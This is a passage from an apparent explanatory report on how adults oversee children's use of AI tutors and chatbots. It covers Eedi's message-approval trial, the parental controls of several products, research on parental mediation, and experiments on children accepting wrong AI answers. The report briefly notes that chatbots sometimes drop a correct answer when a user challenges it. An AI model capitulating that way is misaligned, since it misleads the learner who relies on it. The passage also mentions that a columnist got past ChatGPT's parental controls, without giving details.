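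The effect does not always occur. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people seldom missed rare targets when they could correct their responses, which suggests that many misses are hasty clicks rather than failures to see. In Eedi's trial, an approved message went to the pupil, so a tutor who had second thoughts would have had to send another message. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* did not find the effect either, even among novices, perhaps because the targets were fairly easy to find. Some errors in a tutoring draft are also easy to find, such as Chinese characters in an English sentence. It is harder to notice that a draft mentions three numbers when there should be two, because the tutor has to check the exercise.

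Reading algebra is a different task from searching X-rays, and Eedi's tutors had more to do than wait for a rare fault. They changed about one draft in four, which probably kept them alert, although a tutor who is thinking about a pupil's patience may still overlook a wrong digit. Purely as an illustration, if they missed 30% of errors, as people did in the experiment, the five they caught would imply about two more that reached pupils. (A later section covers what helps reviewers to stay attentive.)

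### How many adults a class would need

The number of adults needed depends mainly on how often drafts arrive and how long each check takes. Suppose, as an invented example, that all 30 pupils in a class are chatting with an AI tutor, each gets a draft a minute, and a check takes 15 seconds. One adult can cover four pupils, so the class needs eight adults, who would have no time to rewrite anything. If they spent half as long on each draft, four adults would be enough, but they would presumably miss more problems.

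Eedi's tutors came close to that figure in a small simulation after the trial, in which colleagues played the pupils. Six tutors took on a new chat every minute until they pressed a "HELP" button or a chat had been inactive for more than a minute. On average they could handle 3.5 chats at once when approving LearnLM's drafts, and 2.3 when writing everything themselves. But the supervised chats took longer (5.1 minutes instead of 3.9), so each tutor's estimated output rose only from about 35 sessions an hour to 41.

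A real class on Eedi's platform would need far fewer than eight adults, because a chat normally starts only after a wrong answer. Going by the number of sessions in the trial, pupils with access to tutoring had about two of these chats in a weekly lesson. A class of 30 would produce around 60 chats an hour, enough to occupy one and a half tutors. A general chatbot that pupils can consult at any time would need a number much closer to eight. The checks would also take longer in a subject like history, where a tutor can't compare the draft with a single correct answer.

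Even on Eedi's platform, the adult accounts for nearly all the cost. The LearnLM Team estimate that a supervised session costs 86 pence, of which less than half a penny is for the AI. A company that wants to offer cheap tutoring to every school therefore has a strong reason to drop the approval step. Groot told The 74 that keeping expert tutors in the loop is expensive and "not a scalable solution".

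In September 2026 Eedi began a trial with more than 15,000 pupils in which the AI writes to them directly. The 74 reports that humans will step in only if a conversation goes badly wrong. *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) registers what appears to be the same trial, but says a human tutor joins when a pupil asks for help. That is quite a different safeguard, because a pupil who has just been told, wrongly, that 3(x − 4) equals 3x − 4 has no reason to ask. The comparison group will have its usual teaching, so the results should show whether the platform as a whole improves pupils' mathematics, but not what difference it makes to have an adult approve each message.

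It is sensible to introduce an AI tutor by having adults approve every message for a term or two, and then fewer as the tool proves reliable. But the evidence for reducing approval has to include a second check of the messages that adults approved, and nobody reported doing one in Eedi's first trial.

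## Parents: settings, conversation and using the tool together

Eedi's tutors read every message before the pupil did, but parents can't do this in the main products that children use at home. They can choose settings beforehand, look at whatever record the company gives them, talk with the child about AI, or use the tool with the child.

### What a parent can see and change

Parents see the most in Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education non-profit Khan Academy. According to Khan Academy's *How do I view my child's Khanmigo chat history?*, a parent can open a full transcript of every conversation, with a red notice below anything the moderation software flagged. But Khan Academy doesn't store pictures, so when a child photographs an exercise, the parent sees only a short AI-written description. If Khanmigo misread a minus sign, the description may leave the sign out or repeat the mistake,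 in which case the parent can't tell that the tutor answered the wrong question.

Meta shows parents the topics their teenagers discuss with Meta AI, but not the conversations themselves. It introduced this feature in April for parents who supervise a teenager on Facebook, Messenger or Instagram (Meta, *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI*, 2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, reports that the feature reached the separate Meta AI app in October, along with a stricter "Limited Content" setting that parents can choose. Parents see up to ten topics from the past seven days, and the teenager sees the same list. A topic appears even if Meta AI declined to answer.

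The topics are broad. According to Meta, a question on any sub-topic displays the main topic and all its possible sub-topics. "Health and Well-being" covers physical health, emotional health, healthcare, and substance use and recovery. A child's question about a sprained ankle therefore produces the same entry as one about how to stop taking pills, and a parent could easily panic about the first or overlook the second.

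A parent who links accounts with a teenager on ChatGPT can't see the teenager's conversations or even their topics. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the parent can set "quiet hours" when ChatGPT is blocked, and can turn off voice, image generation or saved memories. Linking also turns on safeguards by default against graphic content, sexual or romantic roleplay and extreme beauty ideals. The parent has to schedule quiet hours, and has to turn on the setting that starts new chats in study mode, which is meant to help a pupil work through a problem. Parents who have read Keverenge (2026), *OpenAI built a version of ChatGPT that refuses to do your kid's homework*, may be surprised that new chats don't start in study mode by default.

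A parent can't read a linked teenager's conversations, but OpenAI may use them to improve its models unless the parent turns that setting off.

The main decision for a parent of a child under 13 is whether to turn Gemini on or off in Family Link, Google's app for supervising children's accounts. Google also emails the parent when the child first uses Gemini. It doesn't offer this arrangement in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

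Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, shows parents less than it once did. Parents now see only how long a teenager spent in the app and when, according to k-ID, the company that runs the current parent connection. The earlier weekly email, described in Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025), also named the characters the teenager used most. There may be less for parents to see now, since according to eSafety, the Australian online safety regulator, users under 18 have not been able to have open-ended chats with the characters since 25 November 2025. They can still make videos and stories with them.

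| Product | What the parent sees | What the parent can change |
|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo | Full transcripts, but not the pictures | Whether the child has access |
| Meta AI | Up to ten broad topics from the past week | Time limits, breaks and a stricter content setting |
| ChatGPT, ages 13 to 17 | The settings, and a notice in some serious situations | Quiet hours, study mode, content safeguards and individual features |
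| Gemini, under 13 | An email at first use | Whether the child has access |
| Character.AI | Time spent in the app | Nothing |

ChatGPT's controls give parents only half of what Baum and Laux require for oversight through settings. Parents can change the limits at any time, but they can't see what the limits let through or block. To find out, they have to ask the teenager or look at the screen together.

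### What a teenager can refuse

ChatGPT's parental controls work only while the teenager agrees to them. The teenager has to accept an invitation before the accounts are linked, and can unlink them at any time. If that happens, OpenAI tells the parent, who can no longer manage the settings or receive safety notices. On Character.AI the teenager has to invite the parent, and k-ID deletes the invitation if the parent doesn't respond within 14 days. As on ChatGPT, either of them can disconnect.

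The child's ability to end the link is a real weakness at 13 but more defensible at 16. Some teenagers who would refuse a permanent link will accept one they can leave, and the parent at least learns from the notice that it is time for a conversation. But a teenager who is already hiding something has the most reason to decline, so the families who link accounts may not be those with the most to worry about.

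Even a teenager who keeps their account linked to a parent's can get round the controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its guardrails are "not foolproof". Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, tested ChatGPT's parental controls soon after their release in autumn 2025 and got past them within minutes. This was one adult's test of an early version, but it took no technical skill. The basic problem is still that a control applies to one account, and a child may have access to others.

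Content filters have had a mixed reception too. Common Sense Media's testers rated Gemini's versions for under-13s and teenagers "High Risk" in September 2025 because both could still produce unsuitable material. More than a year later, Google still warns parents that its filters are "not perfect". When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, child safety experts told Bonifacic that the company had yet to prove it could be trusted (*Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Parents choosing between these products have little information beyond the companies' own descriptions.

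### When the AI can act as well as answer

Teenagers can use ChatGPT Work, an AI agent that carries out tasks, such as visiting websites or running code, instead of only replying. OpenAI's parental settings include two switches for it, both on by default. One lets Work visit public websites, and the other lets code that it runs connect to online services. Each switch controls only that type of access, so turning off the second does not stop the agent from browsing, searching or using connected apps.

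An agent connected to apps such as email or a calendar may be able to act in the user's name. OpenAI gives parents a switch for Health, which can draw on a teenager's connected health data, but lists no switch for other apps.

Parents can't see what the agent does, because linking accounts gives them no access to a teenager's history or live activity. If a 14-year-old has it look for cheap concert tickets for an afternoon, the parent has no record of which sites it visited or what it typed there. Some warnings also apply only to ordinary chat. For example, OpenAI's notices about possible disordered eating don't cover conversations in Work. A parent who is comfortable with a chatbot that explains algebra might reasonably turn off both agent switches, at least until they can see some record of what the agent does.

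Google keeps some Gemini features from supervised children because of age requirements, and Meta doesn't let teenagers chat with its AI characters. Much of the appeal of these restrictions is that parents don't have to set them or even know about them.

### How many parents know, and how many use the controls

These settings are useful only if a parent knows about the chatbot. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that in autumn 2025 the share of US parents who said their teenager used chatbots was 13 percentage points below the share of teenagers who said they did. Only 18% of parents said their teenager didn't use chatbots, and about three in ten weren't sure. Since roughly a third of teenagers don't use them, those 18% could all be right. Most of the gap seems to come from parents who are unsure rather than mistaken, and uncertainty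 is easier to correct.

The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI, 2026), a non-profit whose members include Google and TikTok, found a similar gap in spring 2026 among families with children aged 10 to 17 in the United States and Australia. In its survey, 27% of parents said their child had used generative AI in the past week, while 38% of children said they had. The gap was smaller for social media. Children also reported doing more schoolwork online than their parents thought. They have little reason to hide schoolwork, which suggests that parents don't see much of what their children do online.

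Parents of younger children may underestimate chatbot use even more. Pew Research Center (2025) found that about one in ten parents of 5- to 12-year-olds said their child ever used a chatbot. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds said they did. Nine- to twelve-year-olds make up about half of the wider age group, so even if no younger child used one, the share across the whole group would be about three in ten. The surveys asked different families different questions, and use was growing in between, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though there very likely is one.

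Even so, four in five British parents of 8- to 14-year-olds were confident that they knew which online platforms their child used, and three in four were confident that they knew what the child saw there, according to the UK government's *Media Literacy Parents Study Management Summary*. The study covered social media, video and gaming, which parents have had longer to get used to than AI tools.

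Much less is known about how many parents use the controls on AI products. Meta reports that the number of US teenagers supervised through its parental tools has more than doubled in a year, but doesn't give the number. FOSI's figures are for whole devices, not AI products specifically. Among families in which the child has a smartphone, 49% use parental controls on it, while 68% have at least one household rule. Of those who use controls on any device, more than 80% of parents and children say the controls work. This shows that families are satisfied, but a parent who never sees a conversation can't tell what a filter missed.

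### Restricting, talking and sharing

Researchers were studying what parents do about television long before children had chatbots, and they call it parental mediation. Valkenburg and colleagues (1999), in *Developing a Scale to Assess Three Styles of Television Mediation*, separated three kinds, which later researchers adapted to the internet:

- **Restrictive mediation** is limiting a child's use of a technology, for example with quiet hours, a filter or a ban.
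- **Active mediation** is talking with the child about what the technology does, what it gets wrong and what it is for.
- **Co-use** is using it together. With television this could mean sitting on the same sofa in silence.

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies, give a rough idea of how well each approach works. *Does Parental Mediation of Media Influence Child Outcomes?* (Collier et al., 2016) combined 57 studies, mostly of older media. Children whose parents restricted or discussed media tended to have fewer problems such as aggression and substance use, and children whose parents watched with them tended to watch more. These associations were small. *Reducing Harm From Media* (Chen and Shi, 2019) combined 52 studies and found that restriction did more to reduce the time children spent on media, whereas talking and co-use did more to reduce the risks. On this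 evidence, setting a limit is the better choice for a parent who wants the child to use a chatbot less, and talking is better for one who worries about what the child makes of its answers.

Most of these studies are surveys, which makes cause hard to establish. Parents often bring in rules after something has gone wrong, which makes strict homes look worse than they are. Parents who discuss television with their children also tend to discuss other subjects with them. *Reducing the Aggression-Promoting Effect of Violent Cartoons* (Nathanson and Cantor, 2000) avoids these problems by using an experiment. Children watched a violent cartoon, and some were asked to think about the victim's feelings as they watched. Boys who watched without that request gave more aggressive answers afterwards than boys who hadn't seen the cartoon. The request prevented this increase, at least for the next few minutes.

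The findings on internet filters are less encouraging. *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (Przybylski and Nash, 2018) compared homes with and without filters in Europe and Britain and found "inconsistent and practically insignificant" links between filtering and whether teenagers came across sexual material online. *Maximizing Opportunities and Minimizing Risks for Children Online* (Livingstone and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 6,400 parents of 6- to 14-year-olds in eight European countries. Restriction was associated with fewer risks but also fewer opportunities, such as learning and creating things online. Combining talk and encouragement with some safety measures, which the paper calls enabling mediation, was associated with more of both.

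It is uncertain how far any of this applies to AI. A parent can watch a television programme before the child does, or read a review of it, but a chatbot's next reply depends on what the child types. That is a reason to rely less on filters and more on talking with the child, who can use the parent's advice in conversations the parent never sees. But this argument is based on how the products work, not on measured outcomes. The large surveys of AI count how many parents set rules or talk with their children, without testing whether the children are better off. UNICEF found that children with stricter parents were less likely to have used AI, but this doesn't show whether those who do use it come to less harm.

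The companies also recommend that parents talk with their children. OpenAI quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, who calls parental controls "just one piece of the puzzle" and says they work best with ongoing conversations and clear family rules. The advice is sensible, though it also suits a company to say that the rest is up to families.

### Who has these conversations

McClain and colleagues found that just over half of US parents of teenagers have talked with their teenager about chatbots, and about four in ten have not. Similarly, more than four in ten 9- to 17-year-olds surveyed by Common Sense Media (2026) said that no parent had ever talked with them about AI safety.

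Relying on parents is difficult because many don't have time or don't understand the tools, and these problems are worse in some homes. McClain and colleagues found that 43% of parents in households earning under $30,000 a year had talked with their teenager about chatbots, compared with 56% in higher-income households. Livingstone and colleagues found that parents relied more on restriction when they or their children had weaker digital skills. If talking is more useful than restriction, the children who most need these conversations are the least likely to have them.

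The price of the product is a smaller obstacle. Khan Academy's *For parents* advertises a $4-a-month subscription that covers up to ten children and includes the chat history. But parents also need time to read that history. A parent who works nights, or who doesn't read the language the child uses for homework, gets very little from it.

Not knowing much about AI need not stop parents from talking to their children about it. Meta's help page has eleven questions for parents to ask, written with the Cyberbullying Research Center, and hardly any require an understanding of AI. One is whether AI has ever told the teenager something that turned out to be wrong. Another is whether the teenager will show the parent how they use it, so that the child does the explaining. A parent can ask either on the way to school. But parents still need time to talk, and a government or company that relies on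 these conversations is relying on time that families have in very unequal amounts.

### Checking an answer together

Google advises parents to explore Gemini with their child and to double-check its responses. In an invented example, a 12-year-old is writing a page about Saturn, and her father has allowed her to use a chatbot. It tells her that Saturn has 146 moons, more than any other planet. Her father, who knows nothing about astronomy, sits down next to her and asks some questions.

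| The father's question | The daughter's answer | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| What did you ask it? | "How many moons does Saturn have?" | The question was clear, so a mistake would be the chatbot's |
| How many facts are in the reply? | Two: the number, and that it is the most | One could be wrong and the other right |
| How do you think it got the number? | "It looked it up." | She assumes a search, though the reply shows no source |
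| Where could we check without a chatbot? | A library book gives 82, and an astronomy website gives 274 | She can find other sources, but they disagree |
| How old is each of them? | The book is from 2020, the web page from 2025 | The number changes as astronomers find more moons |
| What would you have done if I'd been out? | "Put 146." | She doesn't yet check by herself |

The chatbot's number had been correct in 2023. In March 2025 astronomers announced another 128 moons, which brought the total to 274. The daughter writes "274 in March 2025". Including the date means her answer will still be true if more moons are found. The second half of the chatbot's reply, that Saturn has the most moons, was correct.

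The father didn't know the right answer, but he found the mistake by asking where the figure came from and how old it was. He learned the most about his daughter from her answer to the last question, which he could not have found in a transcript. Having her ask the chatbot whether it was sure would have been a poor check, because whether it repeated 146 or apologised and offered another number, they would still have had no evidence from anywhere else.

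Asking about one number took perhaps ten minutes, and nobody can do this for every reply. The aim is for her to ask the third and fourth questions when her father is out, a habit few children seem to have. Ofcom found that few of the children it spoke to questioned the accuracy of AI tools. Four in ten UK teenagers who use AI would trust an AI-generated news article at least as much as one written by a person. (Schools can teach this kind of checking too, as the next section describes.)

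Questions of fact are easier to check. If the daughter had asked whether her best friend was being unfair to her, she and her father would have had no website to compare with the reply. He could still ask her what information the chatbot lacks, since its reply would be based only on her account of the friendship.

### What it costs to read a teenager's chats

A parent with a Khanmigo account can read all of a child's chats. Deciding whether to do so is harder when the child is 15 than when the child is 8, and research that predates chatbots gives some reason for restraint. In *Parental Monitoring: A Reinterpretation*, a study of 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents, Stattin and Kerr (2000) found that parents learned about their children's lives mainly from what the children chose to tell them, and much less from asking questions and setting rules. In *I Still Haven't Found What I'm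 Looking For*, a study that followed nearly 500 Dutch families, Hawk and colleagues (2013) found that when teenagers felt their parents invaded their privacy, they became more secretive and their parents later knew less.

A parent who reads a teenager's chats may end up knowing less if the teenager finds out and stops talking to them. Neither study was about AI, and neither could prove that intrusion causes secrecy, since teenagers with something to hide may also notice intrusion more. But the risk is plausible, particularly when the teenager can open an unsupervised chatbot in seconds.

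Relying on what children volunteer also has a drawback, because a parent who never looks will miss some of what children keep to themselves. Nine in ten children told FOSI that they could talk to their parents if something online made them feel unsafe, but in Common Sense Media's survey only a third of children who had encountered something unsuitable on a chatbot had told a trusted adult. Children may sincerely believe they would speak up and then not do so.

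OpenAI aims to alert parents when something serious has happened and otherwise keeps the conversation private. Khan Academy lets parents read everything and tells each child that they can. Khan Academy's approach is easier to justify for a tutor, because a child has little reason to confide in one, than for a general chatbot, which a teenager might ask about a pregnancy test.

Whatever a parent decides to read, it is better to read it openly. A child who knows that a parent reads the transcripts can choose what to type, and the parent can raise something from them without having to explain how they found out. Meta suggests that parents go through the week's topics with their teenager instead of checking them alone. The list is too vague to be much use for surveillance, but a topic such as "Health and Well-being" is a reasonable way to begin a conversation, even if it turns out to refer to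 something as minor as a sprained ankle.

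## Children checking AI answers themselves

In the Saturn example, the daughter would have copied the chatbot's outdated number if her father had been out. Children often use AI without an adult nearby, so only the child can reject a wrong answer. Blocking AI tools at school doesn't always prevent unsupervised use. In Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), 44% of US teenagers who use AI for schoolwork said they had found an AI tool blocked at school, and 59% of those had used their own phone or laptop instead.

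In the National Literacy Trust's *Young people and teachers' use of generative AI to support literacy*, 42.8% of UK teenagers said they checked AI outputs because they could be wrong, while 25.1% admitted to just copying. But it is easy to say yes to a survey question about checking, and pupils do less well when researchers show them wrong answers.

### How often pupils accept a wrong answer

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested 36 students aged 18 and 19 in their final year of school in Estonia. Each student saw eight puzzles from Kangaroo, a mathematics competition, with screenshots of ChatGPT's solutions. Four of the solutions were right and four were wrong, though this wasn't in the instructions. For each puzzle, students either used ChatGPT's answer or chose from four others.

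The students adopted the wrong answers 52.1% of the time, and all but two of them adopted at least one. The mathematics was within their ability, since the competition sets these puzzles for pupils about five years younger. In one puzzle, Tiit believes that his clock is five minutes fast and that the correct time is 12:00, so his clock must show 12:05. ChatGPT said it showed 11:55 and reasoned from there, and half the students accepted its answer.

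Students rejected wrong answers 69 times but then chose the right one only 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. A child who senses that an answer is wrong still needs a way to find a better one, or someone to ask.

Younger pupils have similar trouble. In *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* (2024), learners played a game in which they judged ChatGPT's answers. Three of the answers were wrong, including one to a multiplication problem, and learners judged these wrong answers to be correct 59% of the time, even though the researchers had already told them that ChatGPT could produce biased outputs. Some learners trusted an answer because its layout looked professional.

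An answer can also be poor without being false. In *The Illusion of Understanding* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025), 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 used ChatGPT on six science problems and rated every answer it gave. They rated 75.9% of the good answers as useful, but also 71.4% of those that the researchers considered vague, circular or superficial. These figures count the middle rating as "useful", although it described an answer as general or incomplete, so they may slightly understate how often pupils noticed the vagueness.

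Only 14 of the 63 pupils ever asked ChatGPT a follow-up question. They asked 22 in total, out of about 400 questions that the class groups sent. Pupils who were more positive about AI were worse at telling good answers from poor ones, as were those who felt they already knew the topic.

Even pupils who discover a mistake may not trust the chatbot any less. In interviews for *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), many Chinese middle-school students who had received wrong answers blamed the way they had asked, and reworded the question or opened a new chat. The wording is sometimes at fault, but a pupil who always blames it will never conclude that the tool is unreliable on a subject.

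### What reading about ChatGPT changed

An obvious remedy is to explain to pupils how chatbots work and where they fail. Educators consider this part of AI literacy, which also includes using AI well and judging its outputs. Puppart and Aru tested a very short explanation. Before the puzzles, 17 of their students, chosen at random, read a general introduction to ChatGPT. The other 19 read the same introduction and then an explanation of how ChatGPT predicts the next word, with examples of its mistakes and tips for using it. Students spent an average of 0.9 minutes on the short text and 4.3 minutes on the longer one.

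| | Introduction only | Introduction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted ChatGPT's correct answers | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Accepted ChatGPT's wrong answers | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Made the right decision, over all eight puzzles | 62.5% | 57.2% |

The explanation may have made students slightly less likely to accept wrong answers, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With so few students, the results are compatible with anything from a drop of about 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. Students who read the explanation did reject more of the correct answers, 36.8% compared with 19.1% in the other group, and that difference was statistically significant. They seem to have become warier of ChatGPT in general without getting better at telling when it was wrong.

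That kind of wariness does more harm as chatbots improve. The researchers chose these puzzles so that ChatGPT, using a 2024 model, would get half of them wrong. If the students had behaved the same way with a chatbot that was wrong one time in twenty, those who read only the introduction would have made the right decision 79% of the time, and those who read the explanation 63%.

The experiment probably exaggerates the harm, though. A student who declined a correct answer could no longer get the puzzle right, because the researchers had removed ChatGPT's answer from the options. A student who wanted to work the puzzle out first would therefore count as rejecting good advice. The same student doing homework might reach ChatGPT's answer independently and lose only a few minutes.

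Telling pupils to take their time may not solve the problem either. Students who spent longer on the wrong answers rejected more of them, but the same was true of the correct answers.

### What two hours of practice changed

A longer lesson had more encouraging results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school, 76 of whom attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop explained how chatbots generate text and why a fluent answer can be wrong, and the class discussed common faults in chatbot answers. Working in small groups, pupils then received a goal and a prompt (the text typed into the chatbot) and predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer. They tried it, judged the result, and rewrote the prompt or asked another question if necessary.

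Two days later, all 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information. In an invented example, pupils might have to explain why a metal bench feels colder than a wooden one beside it, with the suggested prompt "Why is metal cold?" The pupils could use the suggested prompt or write their own.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
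|---|---|---|
| Accepted a prompt that lacked information | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Accepted a well-specified prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 10.29 | 11.38 |

The workshop pupils rejected more of the poor prompts without becoming reliably more suspicious of the good ones. The Estonian text did not produce this selective doubt. When the workshop pupils replaced a good prompt with their own, they did no worse, whereas pupils without the workshop lost about four points out of 20. However, the workshop pupils' final answers were only about one point better on average and still earned little more than half marks.

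The comparison has weaknesses. Clerc and colleagues could not assign pupils at random, so whole classes attended the workshop or not depending on their timetable, and nobody had measured the pupils' ability in science beforehand. Of the 162 pupils who began the study, 19 were left out because they didn't finish all the problems and 27 because they attended the workshop but missed the test. If weaker pupils were more likely to miss the test, the workshop group would look better than it should. The researchers attributed these absences to scheduling at the end of the school year, so they may not have biased the results, but the one-point difference in scores is small enough for such a bias to explain it. The difference in follow-up questions is much larger and harder to attribute to bias.

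### Why the text and the workshop may have had different effects

The workshop lasted two hours rather than four minutes, and pupils spent much of that time practising. This may matter because pupils don't always act on what they notice. Abdelghani and colleagues found that pupils used a suggested prompt 75.9% of the time when they had just judged it to be poor. Clerc and colleagues suspect that their workshop mainly helped pupils act on their judgments, because the trained pupils were not significantly better at distinguishing good prompts from bad ones but did more about the bad ones.

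Practice also seems to help children tell AI agents from people. In a classroom game described in *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school pupils tried to identify AI agents that imitated their classmates. The pupils became more accurate over time, even though the agents' writing became more like their classmates'. They learned to pay less attention to surface features of the language and more to what a real classmate would know or do.

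The researchers also measured different things. A pupil can ask for more detail without knowing whether an answer is right. To reject a wrong solution to a puzzle, a student has to find the faulty step or solve the puzzle themselves, which is much harder. The Estonian text advised students to ask ChatGPT the same question several times, ask for its reasoning and verify facts elsewhere, but the test showed them only a screenshot, so they had no chat to try this in.

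So nobody has shown that a workshop would reduce the 52.1%. Clerc and colleagues didn't include checking facts against outside sources in either the lesson or the test. They also didn't read the pupils' chats, so we don't know whether the extra follow-up questions were searching or amounted to "Are you sure?" *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) describes how chatbots sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it, so asking "Are you sure?" can do harm. A good lesson would have to teach pupils to look for evidence outside the chat as well as to ask follow-up questions.

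Another approach is to have pupils build a chatbot. Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, gave 115 learners aged about 7 to 18 a tool to do this. One control set how confident the chatbot sounded, and a separate bar showed the underlying model's confidence in its answer. The software also added plausible errors to the replies of badly specified chatbots. One middle-school pupil, who understood that a confident tone is no evidence of accuracy, made a chatbot designed to give wrong answers sound more confident, explaining that it had to seem sure of itself "even if they're not".

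Middle- and high-school pupils said afterwards that they understood chatbots' mistakes better, but there was no comparison group. Such statements are also weak evidence of skill. In the French workshop study, pupils' self-reported attitudes to AI and knowledge of it were almost unrelated to how well they did. To find out whether its lessons work, a school should give pupils some wrong answers and count how many they catch.

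Most pupils have had little teaching of this kind. In Common Sense Media's survey of 1,017 US teenagers, 44% said a teacher had discussed when they may use AI for schoolwork, but only 26% said one had discussed how to tell whether AI's information is accurate. Local News Matters' *Kids increasingly turn to AI before adults for help with school* (2026) reports that only about a third of US 9- to 17-year-olds knew that AI can't reliably tell true information from false. Some will have learned this from a parent instead, but many parents have never discussed AI with their children, as the previous section described.

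### Young children notice when a robot is wrong

Experiments with much younger children show that children don't believe everything a machine tells them. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024), 168 children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults played a word-guessing game with a partner on video, either a small humanoid robot or a woman. In each of eight rounds, the player saw an unfamiliar object and three made-up names for it. The partner suggested a name, the player chose one, and the game immediately showed which was correct. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four.

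After the partner's first mistake, most children still followed its next suggestion, but by the last round no more than a quarter followed it in any version of the game. Among adults, between about a third and almost half still did. Once players had seen the partner make a mistake, the rate at which they followed it fell by 45 percentage points among 6- and 7-year-olds and by 33 points among adults. The drop among 4- and 5-year-olds was in between and did not differ reliably from that of either group.

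The "older" children who were more sceptical than adults were in their first years of school, and they were sceptical of the woman as well as the robot. They came mostly from well-off, educated families, and a researcher guided them, whereas the adults played alone online. These factors may explain part of the difference. Even so, parents and teachers can't assume they will notice an unreliable machine sooner than a six-year-old would.

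Even younger children also consider how accurate a machine has been. In *Living in a digital ecology*, Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025) studied 180 Chinese preschoolers with an average age of just over four. The children trusted voice assistants and robots that had been accurate and distrusted those that had not, but they tended to trust people even after mistakes. In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, Li and Yow (2024) studied 120 children aged 3 to 5 in Singapore. The younger ones trusted an inaccurate robot less than an inaccurate person, while the older ones treated the two alike.

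### Why a chatbot's mistakes are harder to notice

Differences in the tasks, more than in age, probably explain why a six-year-old abandons an unreliable robot while an 18-year-old accepts half of ChatGPT's wrong answers. In the word game, a buzzer and a red cross followed every wrong guess, so the children only had to remember the mistakes, not find them. A chatbot's wrong answer looks the same as a right one, and the child may not learn that it was wrong until a teacher marks the homework, if at all.

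The robot's mistakes also came one after another, so it was easy to see that it had become unreliable. A chatbot may answer a hundred questions correctly and then get a simple one wrong, and a child who judges it by its record, as the preschoolers did, will reasonably trust the wrong answer too.

Chatbots also give explanations with their answers. The robot offered a single made-up word, but ChatGPT gave the Estonian students several lines of working, and a reader who follows most of the steps can easily mistake the whole for a proof. Abdelghani and colleagues point out that children can recognise an unsatisfactory explanation from a person by about the age of 10. They suggest that pupils don't use this ability with ChatGPT because it answers a badly worded question smoothly and confidently, whereas a human tutor would ask what the pupil meant.

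Children may keep trusting a chatbot that makes mistakes because it is polite and friendly. The 6- and 7-year-olds in the word game kept their trust for longer in a robot that apologised for its mistakes than in a woman who did the same. Many chatbots apologise as soon as a user corrects them, but the apology doesn't make the next answer more reliable. The preschool studies suggest that young children forgive people more readily than machines, and they may extend some of that forgiveness to a chatbot with a name and a friendly voice. No one has tested this directly with chatbots.

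Children can check some AI answers themselves. When an AI tutor expanded 3(x − 4) = 18 incorrectly, the 13-year-old using it arrived at x = 22/3. Putting that number back into the original equation gives 10 instead of 18, so the pupil could have discovered that the answer was wrong without knowing where the mistake was. Children can also look up a spelling, or try a computer program to see whether it runs. They have no equally quick way to check an explanation of why the First World War began, or advice about a friend.

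### What this means at different ages

Children under about eight can learn from a machine's mistakes if the mistakes are pointed out straight away. With a chatbot, either an adult using it with the child or a program that marks each answer has to do this. It is unreasonable to expect a six-year-old to check a chatbot alone, even one who is sceptical of robots.

Many children aged about 8 to 13 seem to see a confident tone as a good sign. When Ozturk and colleagues let pupils choose how their own chatbots should behave, elementary- and middle-school pupils made them sound more confident than high-school pupils did, and high-school pupils more often had them explain their limits. This difference is tentative because only 15 high-school pupils took part, in a different kind of course. Some middle-school pupils also built chatbots that gave wrong answers on purpose, and one pupil called both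 of their own chatbots "pretty trustworthy" because they did what they were meant to do. An adult may therefore learn more by asking a 12-year-old "How would you know if this was wrong?" than by asking "Do you trust it?"

By ages 13 to 15, pupils can pick up better habits from a short course, at least for two days. Repeating the practice in different subjects, with false answers as well as vague ones, would be sensible. The practice should also include correct answers, because a pupil who sees only mistakes can get full marks by rejecting every answer.

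The problem persists in older students, as the Estonian 18-year-olds show. Ozturk and colleagues cite research in which older children were less likely than younger ones to treat machines as human but more likely to believe the information machines gave them. Knowledge of the subject probably matters more than age. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* reports that students tend to catch obvious errors in familiar work and miss subtle ones in unfamiliar fields, and that even medical trainees detected AI's fabrications with only 55% accuracy.

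This is a problem for anyone who relies on children to check AI answers, because children often ask a chatbot when they don't know the answer. Pupils are in a better position if they work out their own answer before they ask. In Common Sense Media's survey, 43% of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork said they use it to check an answer they have already finished. If the chatbot disagrees, they know that at least one answer is wrong, and they can take both to a teacher.

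## Alerts that call in an adult

A pupil who is thinking about suicide may type those thoughts into a chatbot or search box rather than tell an adult. Some chatbot companies and many schools rely on software to alert an adult when this happens. Under this arrangement, called oversight by exception, the adult is on the loop but sees nothing until the software flags something.

### From a message to an adult

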